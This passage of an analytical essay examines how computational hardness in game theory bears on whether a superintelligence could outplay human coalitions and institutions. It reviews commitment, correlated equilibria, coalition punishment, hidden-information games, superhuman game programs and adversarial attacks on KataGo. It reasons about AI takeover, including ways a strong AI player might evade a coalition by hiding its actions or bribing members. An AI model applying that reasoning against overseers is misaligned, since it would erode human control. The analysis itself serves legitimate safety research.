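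The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which A chooses X with probability 2/3, B chooses X with probability 1/3, and each averages 2/3. Both of B's actions then give B the same average payoff, so B loses nothing by always choosing Y, but if it does, A's average falls to 1/3. If A instead chose X with probability 1/3, it would average 2/3 whatever B did. A therefore averages no more at the equilibrium than with this cautious strategy, and it risks averaging less if B deviates. A can find the cautious strategy with the same kind of linear program as before, without knowing B's payoffs.

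A could know all three equilibria and still not know what to do. It has to get B to expect X, and computing an equilibrium does not achieve that.

### Committing first

Firm A could sign a binding contract to build for standard X. B's best response is then X, and A gets 2. A commitment strategy, also called a Stackelberg strategy, is one that a player (the leader) establishes first and the other player (the follower) then responds to. In 2006 Conitzer and Sandholm worked out how hard the best one is to compute. Their example is a game in which the leader gains by committing to an action that would otherwise be a mistake:

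| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The leader gets 1 more from up than from down, whatever the follower does. Without commitment, the follower therefore expects up and plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to down, the follower plays right and the leader gets 3. Committing to a mixed strategy is better still. If the leader plays down 51 percent of the time, the follower still slightly prefers right, and the leader averages 3.49. If the leader plays each half the time, the follower is indifferent, and the leader averages 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour.

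The follower has to believe the commitment. A leader who merely announced down would gain by switching to up, and the follower would expect this. The follower must also know the probabilities without seeing which action the leader has drawn. Otherwise the follower would respond to up by playing left, and the leader could never average more than 3. A tax authority known to audit a random share of returns is in a similar position. Each audit costs money whatever the taxpayer has done, but the risk of one makes people more honest.

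A leader who commits to a single action can lose every time, as with rock in rock-paper-scissors. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the best mixed commitment gives the leader at least as high a payoff as any Nash equilibrium, because the leader can always commit to their own part of the equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium actions are still best responses to it. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves a version that also covers unfavourable ties.

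To find the best commitment, take each follower action *j* in turn and solve the linear program

maximize Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *u*(*i*, *j*), subject to Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *w*(*i*, *j*) ≥ Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *w*(*i*, *k*) for every follower action *k*,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of leader action *i*, *u* is the leader's payoff and *w* is the follower's. The inequalities ensure that *j* is a best response. The leader then keeps the best of the solutions. In the example, left is a best response when the probability *p* of up is at least one half. The leader then averages 1 + *p*, which is at most 2. Right is a best response when *p* is at most one half, and the leader then averages 3 + *p*, which is at most 3.5.

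For a two-player game given as a payoff table, the linear programs find the leader's best commitment in polynomial time. Trying every mix in steps of one percent would mean checking about 10^40 candidates for a leader with 50 actions. Finding a Nash equilibrium of the same game is PPAD-hard, even though the equilibrium gives the leader no higher payoff than the commitment does.

### When the best commitment is hard to find

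The method above assumes that the leader knows the follower's payoffs. If the follower could be any of several types with different payoffs, and the leader knows only how likely each type is, finding the best commitment is NP-hard. *Responding to Promises* (2024) gives a method that solves *M*^*K* linear programs for *K* types with *M* actions each. With ten actions, that is 1,000 programs for three types and 10^20 for twenty. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022) proves that approximation is also hard in the worst case, since guaranteeing noticeably more than 1/*K* of the best payoff is NP-hard. If no payoffs are negative, a leader can get a 1/*K* share by planning only for the type that can add most to its expected payoff.

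The leader's best strategy is also hard to compute when several followers respond to each other as well as to the leader. Coniglio (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, considers followers who each choose a single action and break ties against the leader. The problem is NP-hard with two followers. With three or more, no polynomial-time method can guarantee the leader even a share of the best payoff that shrinks only polynomially as the game grows, unless P = NP.

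People also complicate the calculation because they tend to choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. *Responding to Promises* notes that no known polynomial-time algorithm finds the best commitment in general, even against one such follower. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (2015) reports that finding the best commitment is NP-hard in games with several turns and either chance or hidden information, though it often takes only polynomial time if the leader can also send the follower recommendations.

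Giving the leader more freedom sometimes makes the best plan easier to compute. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) studies leaders who can also promise payments that depend on the outcome. When only the leader has private information, computing the best plan is NP-hard if the leader must fix one action for each situation, but takes polynomial time if the leader may randomize.

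The ranking can also reverse, so that the best commitment is hard to compute and an equilibrium is easy. *Open problem* (2026) reports this pattern in a class of games where a defender spreads limited resources over many targets and has exponentially many possible allocations. Finding the best commitment in these games is NP-hard, while an apparently fast algorithm finds equilibria, though nobody has proved that it always runs in polynomial time.

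These results all concern the *best* commitment in the worst case. A leader needs only a commitment that improves on the alternative, and in the example above, committing to down captures two thirds of the possible gain. Credibility may limit a superintelligence more than computation does. A legislature can pass a law and a firm can sign an enforceable contract, but an AI system that others can neither inspect nor bind might calculate an excellent commitment and have no way to make it credible.

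### Coordinating through a signal

The two firms choosing a standard could also toss a coin and agree to choose X on heads and Y on tails. Each would average 1.5, more than twice their average in the mixed equilibrium, and neither would gain by ignoring the coin if the other followed it. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, an idea Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In general, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known probability distribution and advises each player only of their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player does best by following the advice when the others follow theirs.

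Correlated equilibria are easy to compute because their conditions are linear inequalities in the probabilities of whole combinations of actions. There is one inequality for each action a player may be advised to take and each alternative to it, and it holds if the player would not gain by switching. Two players with 50 actions each have 2,500 unknown probabilities and 4,900 such inequalities, which an ordinary computer can handle by linear programming. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomize independently, so the probability of each combination is the product of two unknowns. This makes the inequalities nonlinear, so linear programming no longer applies to them.

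Conitzer and Dmytro Korzhyk showed in 2011 that you can find the leader's best commitment from the same inequalities that define correlated equilibrium, by dropping the leader's own and maximizing the leader's payoff subject to the rest. Removing constraints cannot lower a maximum, so the best commitment gives the leader at least as high a payoff as any correlated equilibrium.

Correlated equilibria are no longer easy to find when one player's choices restrict what another may do. This happens, for example, when bidders with fixed budgets compete in a series of auctions, because each bidder's spending depends on everyone's bids. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete under such constraints. For two players, the proof applies when the allowed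 error shrinks like 1 divided by a fixed power of the game's size.

A simplified version of the argument starts from a two-player zero-sum game and requires the first player to use each action as often as the second does. The first player then has only one permitted mix of actions and cannot deviate from it. Because the game is zero-sum, adding the two players' incentive conditions cancels the payoffs that depend on how their actions are correlated. The remaining condition is that the second player's frequencies must be a best response to themselves. For suitably chosen payoffs, finding such frequencies amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium of another game. A platform that coordinated budget-limited bidders would therefore have no efficient method that works in every case, although real auctions need not resemble the hard cases.

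### One player against several

Strategic dominance requires beating coalitions as well as individuals, and coalitions often rely on threats. Players who meet repeatedly can agree on a pattern of play and punish anyone who departs from it. According to the *folk theorem*, such threats can sustain almost any achievable set of average payoffs in which each player gets at least their *minmax* payoff, the most they can secure when everyone else is trying to hurt them. This made equilibria of repeated games look easy to find, and with two players they are, because the harshest punishment can be found by solving a zero-sum game with a linear program.

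This approach is harder with three players. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) showed that computing the harshest punishment two players can inflict on a third is NP-hard if the two must randomize independently. The proof uses the problem of giving each of *n* points one of three colours so that no two joined points match. Each punisher names a point and a colour. The target wins if the two answers contradict each other or if it guesses a point that one of them named. If a valid colouring exists, the punishers can name random points coloured accordingly, and the target wins only 1/*n* of the time. If none exists, the target can win at least 1/*n* + 1/(3*n*²) of the time. Computing the harshest punishment precisely would therefore reveal whether a valid colouring exists. For 100 points, however, the guaranteed difference is only 1 in 30,000, so the proof leaves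 open whether a slightly weaker punishment is easy to find.

"The Myth of the Folk Theorem" shows that finding an equilibrium of a repeated three-player game is PPAD-hard, as it is for a two-player game played once. The proof adds a third player, the "kibitzer", to a two-player game. The kibitzer picks one of the other players and suggests a different action. That player pays the kibitzer whatever the suggestion would have gained, or collects from the kibitzer whatever it would have lost. The payments sum to zero and each player can guarantee at least zero, so everyone must average zero in any equilibrium of the repeated game. But the kibitzer can profit unless the other two are playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so finding an equilibrium of the repeated game is at least as hard as finding one of the original.

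Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept this proof but dispute its significance. Borgs and colleagues let a player who breaks the agreement use unlimited computation, and do not let players keep the results of earlier calculations. Halpern and colleagues limit every player to polynomial-time computation and let them keep earlier results. Under these conditions, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium for any fixed number of sufficiently patient players, provided secure public-key encryption exists.

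Their solution depends on punishers coordinating in secret, which can make a punishment much stronger. Suppose two punishers each show heads or tails, and the target wins 1 if they differ or if the target correctly names the side they both show. If the punishers randomize independently, they can hold the target to an average of 0.75 at best. If they share a secret coin toss, they always match, and the target averages 0.5. Such a shared plan is also easy to compute, because its unknowns are again the probabilities of whole combinations of moves.

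In Halpern and colleagues' strategy, the players coordinate a punishment without a private channel. They repeat an agreed sequence of moves until someone deviates. The others then use their moves as zeros and ones to publish encryption keys, and one of them sends the rest an encrypted random number. From this number they all generate the same stream of apparently random choices, which they use to punish the deviator. The deviator sees every move but cannot predict the next one without breaking the encryption. In a refined version, the punishment ends after a limited time and the players keep changing keys, so that carrying out the threat is worthwhile for those who made it.

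A coalition whose members can coordinate secretly acts as a single opponent, and the value of the resulting two-sided game limits what even a superintelligence can win from it. Computational hardness protects the coalition here, much as in Adams's proposal to build barriers out of hard problems. If the members cannot coordinate secretly, they can limit the strong player less, and they may be unable to compute their best punishment.

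The protection works only if the members notice the violation, know what would hurt the violator, and remain willing to punish. A strong player does not have to break the encryption if it can hide its actions or pay a member to reveal the shared number. Finding the best way to divide a large coalition may well be intractable, but a single defection can expose the plan.

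## Why optimal play with hidden information is hard

A payoff table needs a row or column for every strategy, and in a game with many moves, a strategy must specify what to do in every situation that might come up. Even a card game with three cards can need a table of 1,728 cells. Hidden information makes optimal play harder because players must choose without knowing which of several situations they are in. The added difficulty depends mainly on how long the game can last and what each player can see.

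### Poker with three cards

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, the mathematician Harold Kuhn solved a game that keeps the main features of poker but uses only three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Two players each put one unit into the pot and draw a card. The first player either passes or bets another unit. After a bet, the second player either calls by betting too, or folds and loses the unit already paid. After a pass, the second player can also pass or bet. If the second player bets, the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

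A *game tree* shows every way a game can go. The tree for this game starts with six possible deals, and each deal can play out in five ways, so the tree has 30 endings. A first player who holds the 2 cannot tell whether the opponent holds the 1 or the 3. These two positions belong to one *information set*, a group of positions that look the same to the player who has to move, so the player must follow the same strategy in all of them.

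In chess, a player can in principle work backward from the end of the game, because the best move in a position depends only on what can happen after it. This doesn't work in poker, because whether to call a bet with a middling hand depends on how often the opponent would have bet with a weak one, and that decision lies on a different branch of the game tree.

Bluffing follows from this dependence. Suppose the first player passes and the second holds the 1, which loses every showdown. If the second player never bet with the 1, a bet would signal the 3, and a first player with the 2 would always fold. If the second player always bet with the 1, the first player would always call with the 2. Let the second player bluff with probability *b*. Facing a bet with the 2, the first player loses 1 by folding. Calling wins 2 against a bluff and loses 2 against the 3, and these cases occur in the ratio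 *b* to 1, so calling averages

2(*b* − 1) / (*b* + 1).

This equals −1 when *b* = 1/3. At that rate the first player gains nothing by calling more often or less often.

Kuhn shows that the second player's only optimal bluffing rate is one third, and that the second player then wins 1/18 of a unit per hand on average. His payoff table also implies that a second player who never bluffed would lose at least 1/18 per hand to a best response. But if the bet is twice the ante, both players can play optimally without bluffing, and neither has an advantage.

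### Solving the tree instead of the table

The first player has three plans for each card: bet, pass and then call, or pass and then fold. That makes 27 strategies. The second player has four plans for each card, which makes 64 strategies, so the table has 1,728 cells. Each additional information set multiplies the number of strategies, so a player with 40 information sets and two moves at each can have about a trillion strategies.

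The *sequence form* avoids this growth. A sequence is a list of a player's own moves up to some point in the tree, such as "pass with the 2, then call". Each sequence gets a weight *x*, the probability that the player makes all those moves if the cards and the opponent allow it. For the first player's decisions with the 2, the weights must satisfy

*x*(pass) + *x*(bet) = 1

*x*(pass, call) + *x*(pass, fold) = *x*(pass).

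The chance of reaching an ending is the chance of the deal times one weight for each player. The average payoff is therefore linear in each player's weights when the other's are fixed, so the linear programming that solves zero-sum payoff tables also works here. In Kuhn's game, each player has just 13 sequences, including the empty one.

von Stengel (1999), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, explains that the size of this linear program grows only in proportion to the tree. A two-player zero-sum game with hidden information is thus solvable in time polynomial in the size of its tree. The method requires *perfect recall*, which means that players never forget their own earlier moves or what they knew when they made them. von Stengel traces the result to I. V. Romanovskii's work of 1962, which English-speaking researchers overlooked for decades. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel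 (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*, also used the sequence form for general-sum games, where the computation follows a path much as Lemke–Howson does and has no guarantee of polynomial time.

Hidden information alone therefore does not make these games intractable relative to the size of their trees, but a tree can be exponentially larger than the rules that generate it. A game with 100 moves and two options at each has about 10^30 endings, even if its rules fit on a page.

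### What "generalized" means

Hardness results describe how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. Ordinary chess is always played on 64 squares, so a finite table could in principle list the best move in every position, and by this measure the game is easy. Theorists therefore study *generalized* chess, which is played on boards of any size, with more pieces on larger boards.

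Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that generalized chess without the fifty-move rule is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go under Japanese rules two years later. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the hardness of these games doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, unlike the hardness of computing Nash equilibria.

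These theorems give premise 2 of the objection firmer support, but only for games whose size can grow without limit. No polynomial-time program can determine the winner from every position on every size of board. The theorems imply nothing about the ordinary board, where programs beat the best human players without having solved the game. They also don't imply that a particular war or takeover battle is hard, since its size is fixed too.

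In *Constraint Logic* (2008), Erik Demaine and Robert Hearn classify generalized games by their players and length. They call a game's length limited if the number of moves is at most polynomial in the size of the board.

| Type of game | Limited length | Unlimited length |
|---|---|---|
| No player (a simulation) | P | PSPACE |
| One player (a puzzle) | NP | PSPACE |
| Two players who see everything | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
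| Teams with hidden information | NEXPTIME | Undecidable |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Two-player games of limited length belong to it because a program can examine one line of play at a time and reuse the memory for the next. Without the limit, pieces can move back and forth for exponentially many turns, and a single line may no longer fit in a polynomial amount of memory. NEXPTIME, or NEXP, is a larger version of NP in which the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long.

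### From one player to a team

Planning can be hard even without an opponent. Suppose a doctor is choosing treatments for a patient whose illness shows only through symptoms. If the doctor knew the patient's exact condition at every step and the probabilities of each treatment's effects, a polynomial-time method could find the best plan. With only symptoms, the plan has to cover every possible history of observations, and two possible observations a day produce about a million histories in 20 days. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) reports that planning for such problems over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, as Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999.

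Games of unlimited length are harder than chess when the opponent has private information. *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1984) proved that deciding who wins such games is complete for doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. A player who cannot see the whole position has to keep track of every position the game might be in. Ten hidden yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 positions, and about 10^308 different sets of those positions that a player might consider possible.

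Optimal play is hard to compute for a team whose members see different things, even when the game is short and has no opponent. Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for two or more such agents over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete. Their proof uses a puzzle in which square tiles must cover a grid and only certain types may lie next to each other. Each agent sees one randomly chosen cell and names a tile for it. The team receives a penalty if the agents name different tiles for the same cell or incompatible tiles for neighbouring cells, or if the first agent names the wrong tile for the starting corner.

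The agents can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the entire grid. If each coordinate has 100 bits, the grid has about 10^60 cells, yet revealing the two positions takes only 400 steps. The difficulty comes entirely from having to act on separate information, because if the agents could tell each other which cells they had seen, they would only need two tiles that fit those cells.

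If play can go on without limit, no algorithm can settle every case. *Characterizing the Decidability of Finite State Automata Team Games with Communication* (Coulombe and Lynch, 2022) studies a game in which two teammates face one opponent who sees everything. In each round, the opponent gives each teammate one bit, and each teammate answers with one bit without knowing what the other received or answered. A machine with finitely many internal states reads all the bits and determines whether anyone has won. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether the team can force a win. If the teammates saw everything, a computer could decide this by checking the finite list of states. With separate information, each teammate must act on a private history that may grow forever, and the machine can test their answers against each other, as in the tiling puzzle.

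The problem is easier when information is *hierarchical*, meaning that the players can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as the one below. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) notes that an algorithm can then decide who wins. But Peterson, Reif and Azhar proved that each additional group of players with its own information can add another exponential to the running time. They found no such growth in games with a time limit. Many real contests have deadlines, so the undecidability results don't apply to them.

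### A real game that no algorithm can solve

*Magic: The Gathering* is a trading card game in which players build decks from more than 20,000 cards. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) proved in *Magic: The Gathering Is Turing Complete* that no algorithm can determine the winner from every position, even with tournament-legal decks. The rules already allow any number of creatures on the table, so they did not have to generalize the game.

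Their construction is a general-purpose computer made of cards. A row of creatures serves as its memory. Each creature's type represents one of 18 symbols, and its strength marks its place in the row. Other cards carry out the program by creating a new creature whenever one dies. The first player wins if the program stops, and the game is a draw if the program runs forever. Predicting the result therefore means solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. A follow-up, *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020), proves that optimal play is at least as hard as deciding the truth of every statement of arithmetic.

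In Churchill and colleagues' construction, neither player has any choices left and no information is hidden. The undecidability arises because the game can run arbitrary programs, and it affects both players equally. Ordinary matches don't contain this construction, so tournament players still win by being better than their opponents. This kind of undecidability is therefore weak evidence that intelligence gives only a small advantage.

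### A single reasoner against an organization

Bernstein and colleagues compare planning for one agent with planning for a team over a limited number of steps. Known exact methods for one agent take exponential time in the worst case, while the team problem most likely takes doubly exponential time. A superintelligence with a single shared memory resembles the single agent, and a government whose ministries, courts and army know different things resembles the team. If the comparison is right, computational limits would constrain the government more than the superintelligence. This is an inference from the theorems, since Bernstein and colleagues discuss robots and spacecraft and do not consider a machine competing with an institution.

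One weakness of the inference is that the one-agent problem has no opponent. The rest of the world is modeled as a mechanism with known probabilities, but a government notices what a rival does and responds. A superintelligence facing an opponent with private information would have a problem closer to Reif's two-player problem, which is also doubly exponential.

Members of an organization also talk to each other. Coulombe and Lynch worked out how much communication between teammates makes the problem decidable. If each can send the other one bit per round before answering, they share all the information and the problem drops to PSPACE. If only one of them can send that bit, the problem is still decidable, though the known method needs exponential memory. If both send less than one bit per round on average, it stays undecidable. The proof of undecidability uses a game in which each teammate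 must repeat bits that only the other received, so passing those bits on uses up the whole channel. Officials share far less than they observe, but most of what they observe has no bearing on a given decision, and their work is not normally designed to block useful messages.

Many organizations also pass information up a chain of command. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024) gives a method that uses this structure to plan for one member at a time, which greatly reduces the computation without giving up optimality.

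A harder optimization problem does not necessarily mean worse results. Private observations make a team's best available result harder to find, but they can only improve that result, because members can always ignore them and act only on what they all know, which reduces their task to the one-agent problem. A ministry that follows a simple reporting rule may do well without finding the best way to use everything its staff know.

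If a superintelligence ran as thousands of copies in different places, it would also be a team, and the copies would face the same problem unless they shared what they saw as fast as they had to act on it. They could probably exchange information much faster than human officials can, but an institution could narrow this communication advantage by improving its own communication.

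## How programs beat people at games they cannot solve

Programs now beat the best human players at several games with hidden information. In one of them, a restricted form of poker, the winning program plays almost optimally. In the others, nobody knows how far short of optimal the programs fall. Premise 2 of the objection may be true of all these games, but the best human players still lose to the programs.

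### Learning from regret

Linear programming solves Kuhn's three-card poker, but the poker people usually play has too many information sets for this method. Most strong poker programs have instead used *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), in which a program approaches an equilibrium by playing against itself. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by always taking the one action that turned out best.

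CFR builds on a simpler procedure, *regret matching*, which keeps a running total for each action of how much better it would have done than the player's actual choices. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) illustrates it with rock-paper-scissors. A player throws rock against paper and loses 1. Paper would have tied, which is 1 better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better. The totals for rock, paper and scissors are now 0, 1 and 2, so the player next chooses them with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose the player then throws scissors against rock. Rock would have done 1 better and paper 2 better, so the totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

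An opponent who knew this rule could compute the same totals and exploit the bias in each throw. A computer avoids the problem by playing both sides and keeping the average of each side's strategies over all rounds. Suppose that in a two-player zero-sum game the first side has averaged a payoff of *v* and neither side's average regret exceeds ε. The first side's average strategy then earns it at least *v* − ε against any opponent, and no strategy earns the first side more than *v* + ε against the second side's average strategy. Each average strategy therefore has an exploitability of at most 2ε, and this limit shrinks towards zero as play continues.

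CFR applies regret matching at every information set:

1. Give every action at every information set the same probability.
2. For each action, calculate the average payoff of taking it there and then following the current strategies.
3. Subtract the average payoff of the current mix of actions. Multiply the difference by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices would bring the game to that information set, and add the result to the action's total.
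4. Set new probabilities in proportion to the positive totals, and repeat from step 2.

The word "counterfactual" refers to step 3, which uses the chance of reaching the position if the player had tried to get there, regardless of the player's actual earlier choices.

Suppose the first player in Kuhn's game holds the 2, has passed and now faces a bet. In the first round of the calculation, both players choose every action half the time, so the bet is equally likely to come from the 1 or the 3. Calling averages 0 and folding loses 1, so an even mix averages −0.5. Calling is therefore 0.5 better than the mix, and folding is 0.5 worse. The chance of holding the 2 and facing a bet after a pass is 1/6, and multiplying the differences by it gives totals of +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, so in the next round this player always calls. But if the first player always calls, the second player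 loses 2 by bluffing with the 1, instead of losing 1 by passing, and so has a reason to bluff less. Each player's strategy keeps changing in response to the other's, while the averages of their strategies approach an equilibrium.

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) explains why this works on large games. The totals at the separate information sets put an upper limit on the player's regret in the whole game, so the algorithm never has to list complete strategies. Its memory use grows in proportion to the number of information sets, while that of efficient linear programming methods grows with the square of that number.

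### A poker game that is nearly solved

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes, has about 3.19 × 10^14 decision points. In 1997 Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote that researchers were nowhere near solving full-scale poker and would probably never solve it. In 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em.

They used a variant called CFR+. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after each round, updates the players in turn, and gives later rounds more weight in the average. The reset lets an action that did badly early on return as soon as it proves useful, without first having to make up a large negative total. Bowling and colleagues dropped the average and kept the final strategies, which turned out to be less exploitable. The calculation ran for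 68.5 days on 200 computers, or about 900 years of work for a single processor core.

Bowling and colleagues calculated the best response to the resulting program, Cepheus, across the whole game. That response would win an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is Cepheus's exploitability. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand, and a player who folded every hand would lose an average of 750 thousandths. A person who played the best response for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour, would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

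Cepheus also made it possible to compare older programs' exploitability with what they lost to a nearly optimal opponent. Both columns are in thousandths of a big blind per game:

| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Hyperborean 2009 was the most exploitable program in the table, yet it lost less to Cepheus than the 2007 version did. A best response would have won 441 from it, and Cepheus won about 4 percent of that, because equilibrium play doesn't adjust to an opponent's particular mistakes. These figures contradict premise 1 both because programs far from optimal nearly broke even against near-optimal play and because that play missed most of the available winnings.

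Human visitors to the Cepheus website did worse. Bowling and colleagues ranked the 821 usernames with at least 500 games each by their results in half of their games. In the other half, the bottom fifth lost 225 thousandths of a big blind per game and the top fifth lost 87. For comparison, professionals commonly aim to win 50 per game from a weaker opponent.

### Larger poker games

Players in no-limit hold'em can bet any amount up to all their chips, which raises the number of decision points for two players to around 10^161. Nobody can store a strategy for a game of that size, let alone calculate its exploitability. But in January 2017 a program called Libratus beat four top professionals over 20 days and 120,000 hands, as Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, almost three times the professionals' usual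 target against weaker players.

Libratus had three parts, which Brown and Sandholm describe in *Libratus*. The first solved a simplified game that treated similar hands and bet sizes as identical, which gave the program a rough plan. The second worked out a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand as play went on. The third added bet sizes to the plan between sessions, choosing ones that the professionals had used and the plan lacked. Libratus won without calculating an equilibrium of the full game or modelling any opponent's habits.

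In six-player poker, there is also no theoretical reason to seek an equilibrium, because players who each aim for a different one can all do badly, like the two firms choosing a standard. Facebook AI, which developed the program Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, therefore aimed only to beat strong human players over the long run. Pluribus's algorithms were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. According to Carnegie Mellon University, it also beat two other professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, who each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it. In the 10,000-hand experiment, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. The margin is a little under two standard errors, so this evidence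 is weaker than the evidence for Libratus. Poker's rules also forbid collusion, so the professionals at each table were competing with each other, which made them easier to beat than a coalition of five.

### Diplomacy

Coalitions are central to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time. Players can make and break any promise, and the game involves no chance. In 2022 Meta entered a program called Cicero in 40 games of an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game.

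Cicero combined a language model, which wrote its messages, with a planning system that predicted the other players' moves and chose its own. Diplomacy has many equilibria, and people settle on only some of them, so a program trained only against itself can learn conventions that no human shares. Cicero's designers therefore did not rely on self-play alone, and had the planner keep its predictions close to how people had played in past games.

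This result was strong but not superhuman, and it came from a game where persuasion matters as much as calculation. Cicero's opponents also didn't know they were playing a machine, so they had no reason to unite against it. An AI system acting openly would lack that advantage.

### Games with far more hidden information

A player in Texas hold'em can have only 1,326 different two-card hands. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. The methods that worked for poker require too much computation when there are so many hidden possibilities. The program DeepNash reached the top three on an online Stratego platform, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but the best human players were still stronger.

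*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents a program called Ataraxos that overtook them. It learned by playing 163 million games against itself, with no initial knowledge of strategy. Self-play can cycle through strategies without improving, so the training procedure also penalizes the program for becoming too predictable. The penalty starts strong and weakens during training, and the changes to the strategy get smaller along with it. A second network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from the information available to Ataraxos. Before each move, the program draws many plausible arrangements of those pieces from this network, plays each candidate move forward under them, and shifts its choice towards the moves that lead to better positions.

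Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 Stratego games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Attendees at the 2025 world championship played another 40 games against Ataraxos and won two. Training cost a few thousand dollars, and the main training run used about 1/500 as much computation as the earlier Stratego effort.

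The same techniques produced programs for Hanabi and *dou dizhu*, two games in which teammates hold different information. Computing optimal play for such teams is among the hardest problems in the previous section, but the programs still improved on the best existing ones. Sokota and colleagues did not test either program against human champions.

Fog of War chess differs from ordinary chess mainly in that players see only the squares their own pieces can move to and win by capturing the king. A player may have to consider a million possible positions, and reasoning about what each side knows about the other's knowledge can expand this to 10^18. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that leaves out most of these positions. It lists every position consistent with what it has seen and samples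 at most a few hundred of them. It also drops any position if it knows that the opponent knows that it has ruled that position out. It then calculates an approximate equilibrium of the small game that remains. It judges positions with an ordinary chess program, which assumes that both players can see the whole board.

These shortcuts can discard something relevant, and Zhang and Sandholm say the method is not always sound in theory. Even so, Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player 16–4 and won 97 of 100 completed games against other people, while running on consumer hardware. It played better when its moves were less random than in the equilibrium it calculated, scoring 70 percent against a version without that restriction.

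Programs have also reached this level in at least one real-time strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, though they still won 26 and 36 percent of their games against it.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak play

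You can't tell how exploitable a program is from its record against the best human players, as Hyperborean 2009 illustrates. In Stratego and no-limit poker, nobody can calculate the best response to a program's strategy, but researchers can train another program to look for a good one. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues did this for Go in 2022 and 2023 by training an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, which plays far better than any person. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

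The attacker was not a strong Go player in general. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, which KataGo rated as safe until it was too late to save. People can learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it without a computer's help during play to win 14 of 15 games against a top program.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on such positions. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training an attacker and a defender against each other, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but new attackers trained against each defended program still beat it. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the same ring.

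These results are the best evidence from games that a weaker side can defeat a stronger one, but the attacker needed a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its losses and that it could play as often as it liked. Before releasing an AI system, its developers have the same access and could use it to find ways of beating the system. A government facing a rival's system would rarely have a copy to practise on. Niemeijer, who had only 20 games against Ataraxos, found no comparable weakness in it.

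Human institutions can have the same vulnerability. A tax office or procurement agency that follows published rules resembles a fixed program, and a patient opponent can test its rules with many small attempts.

### Better than the opponent is enough

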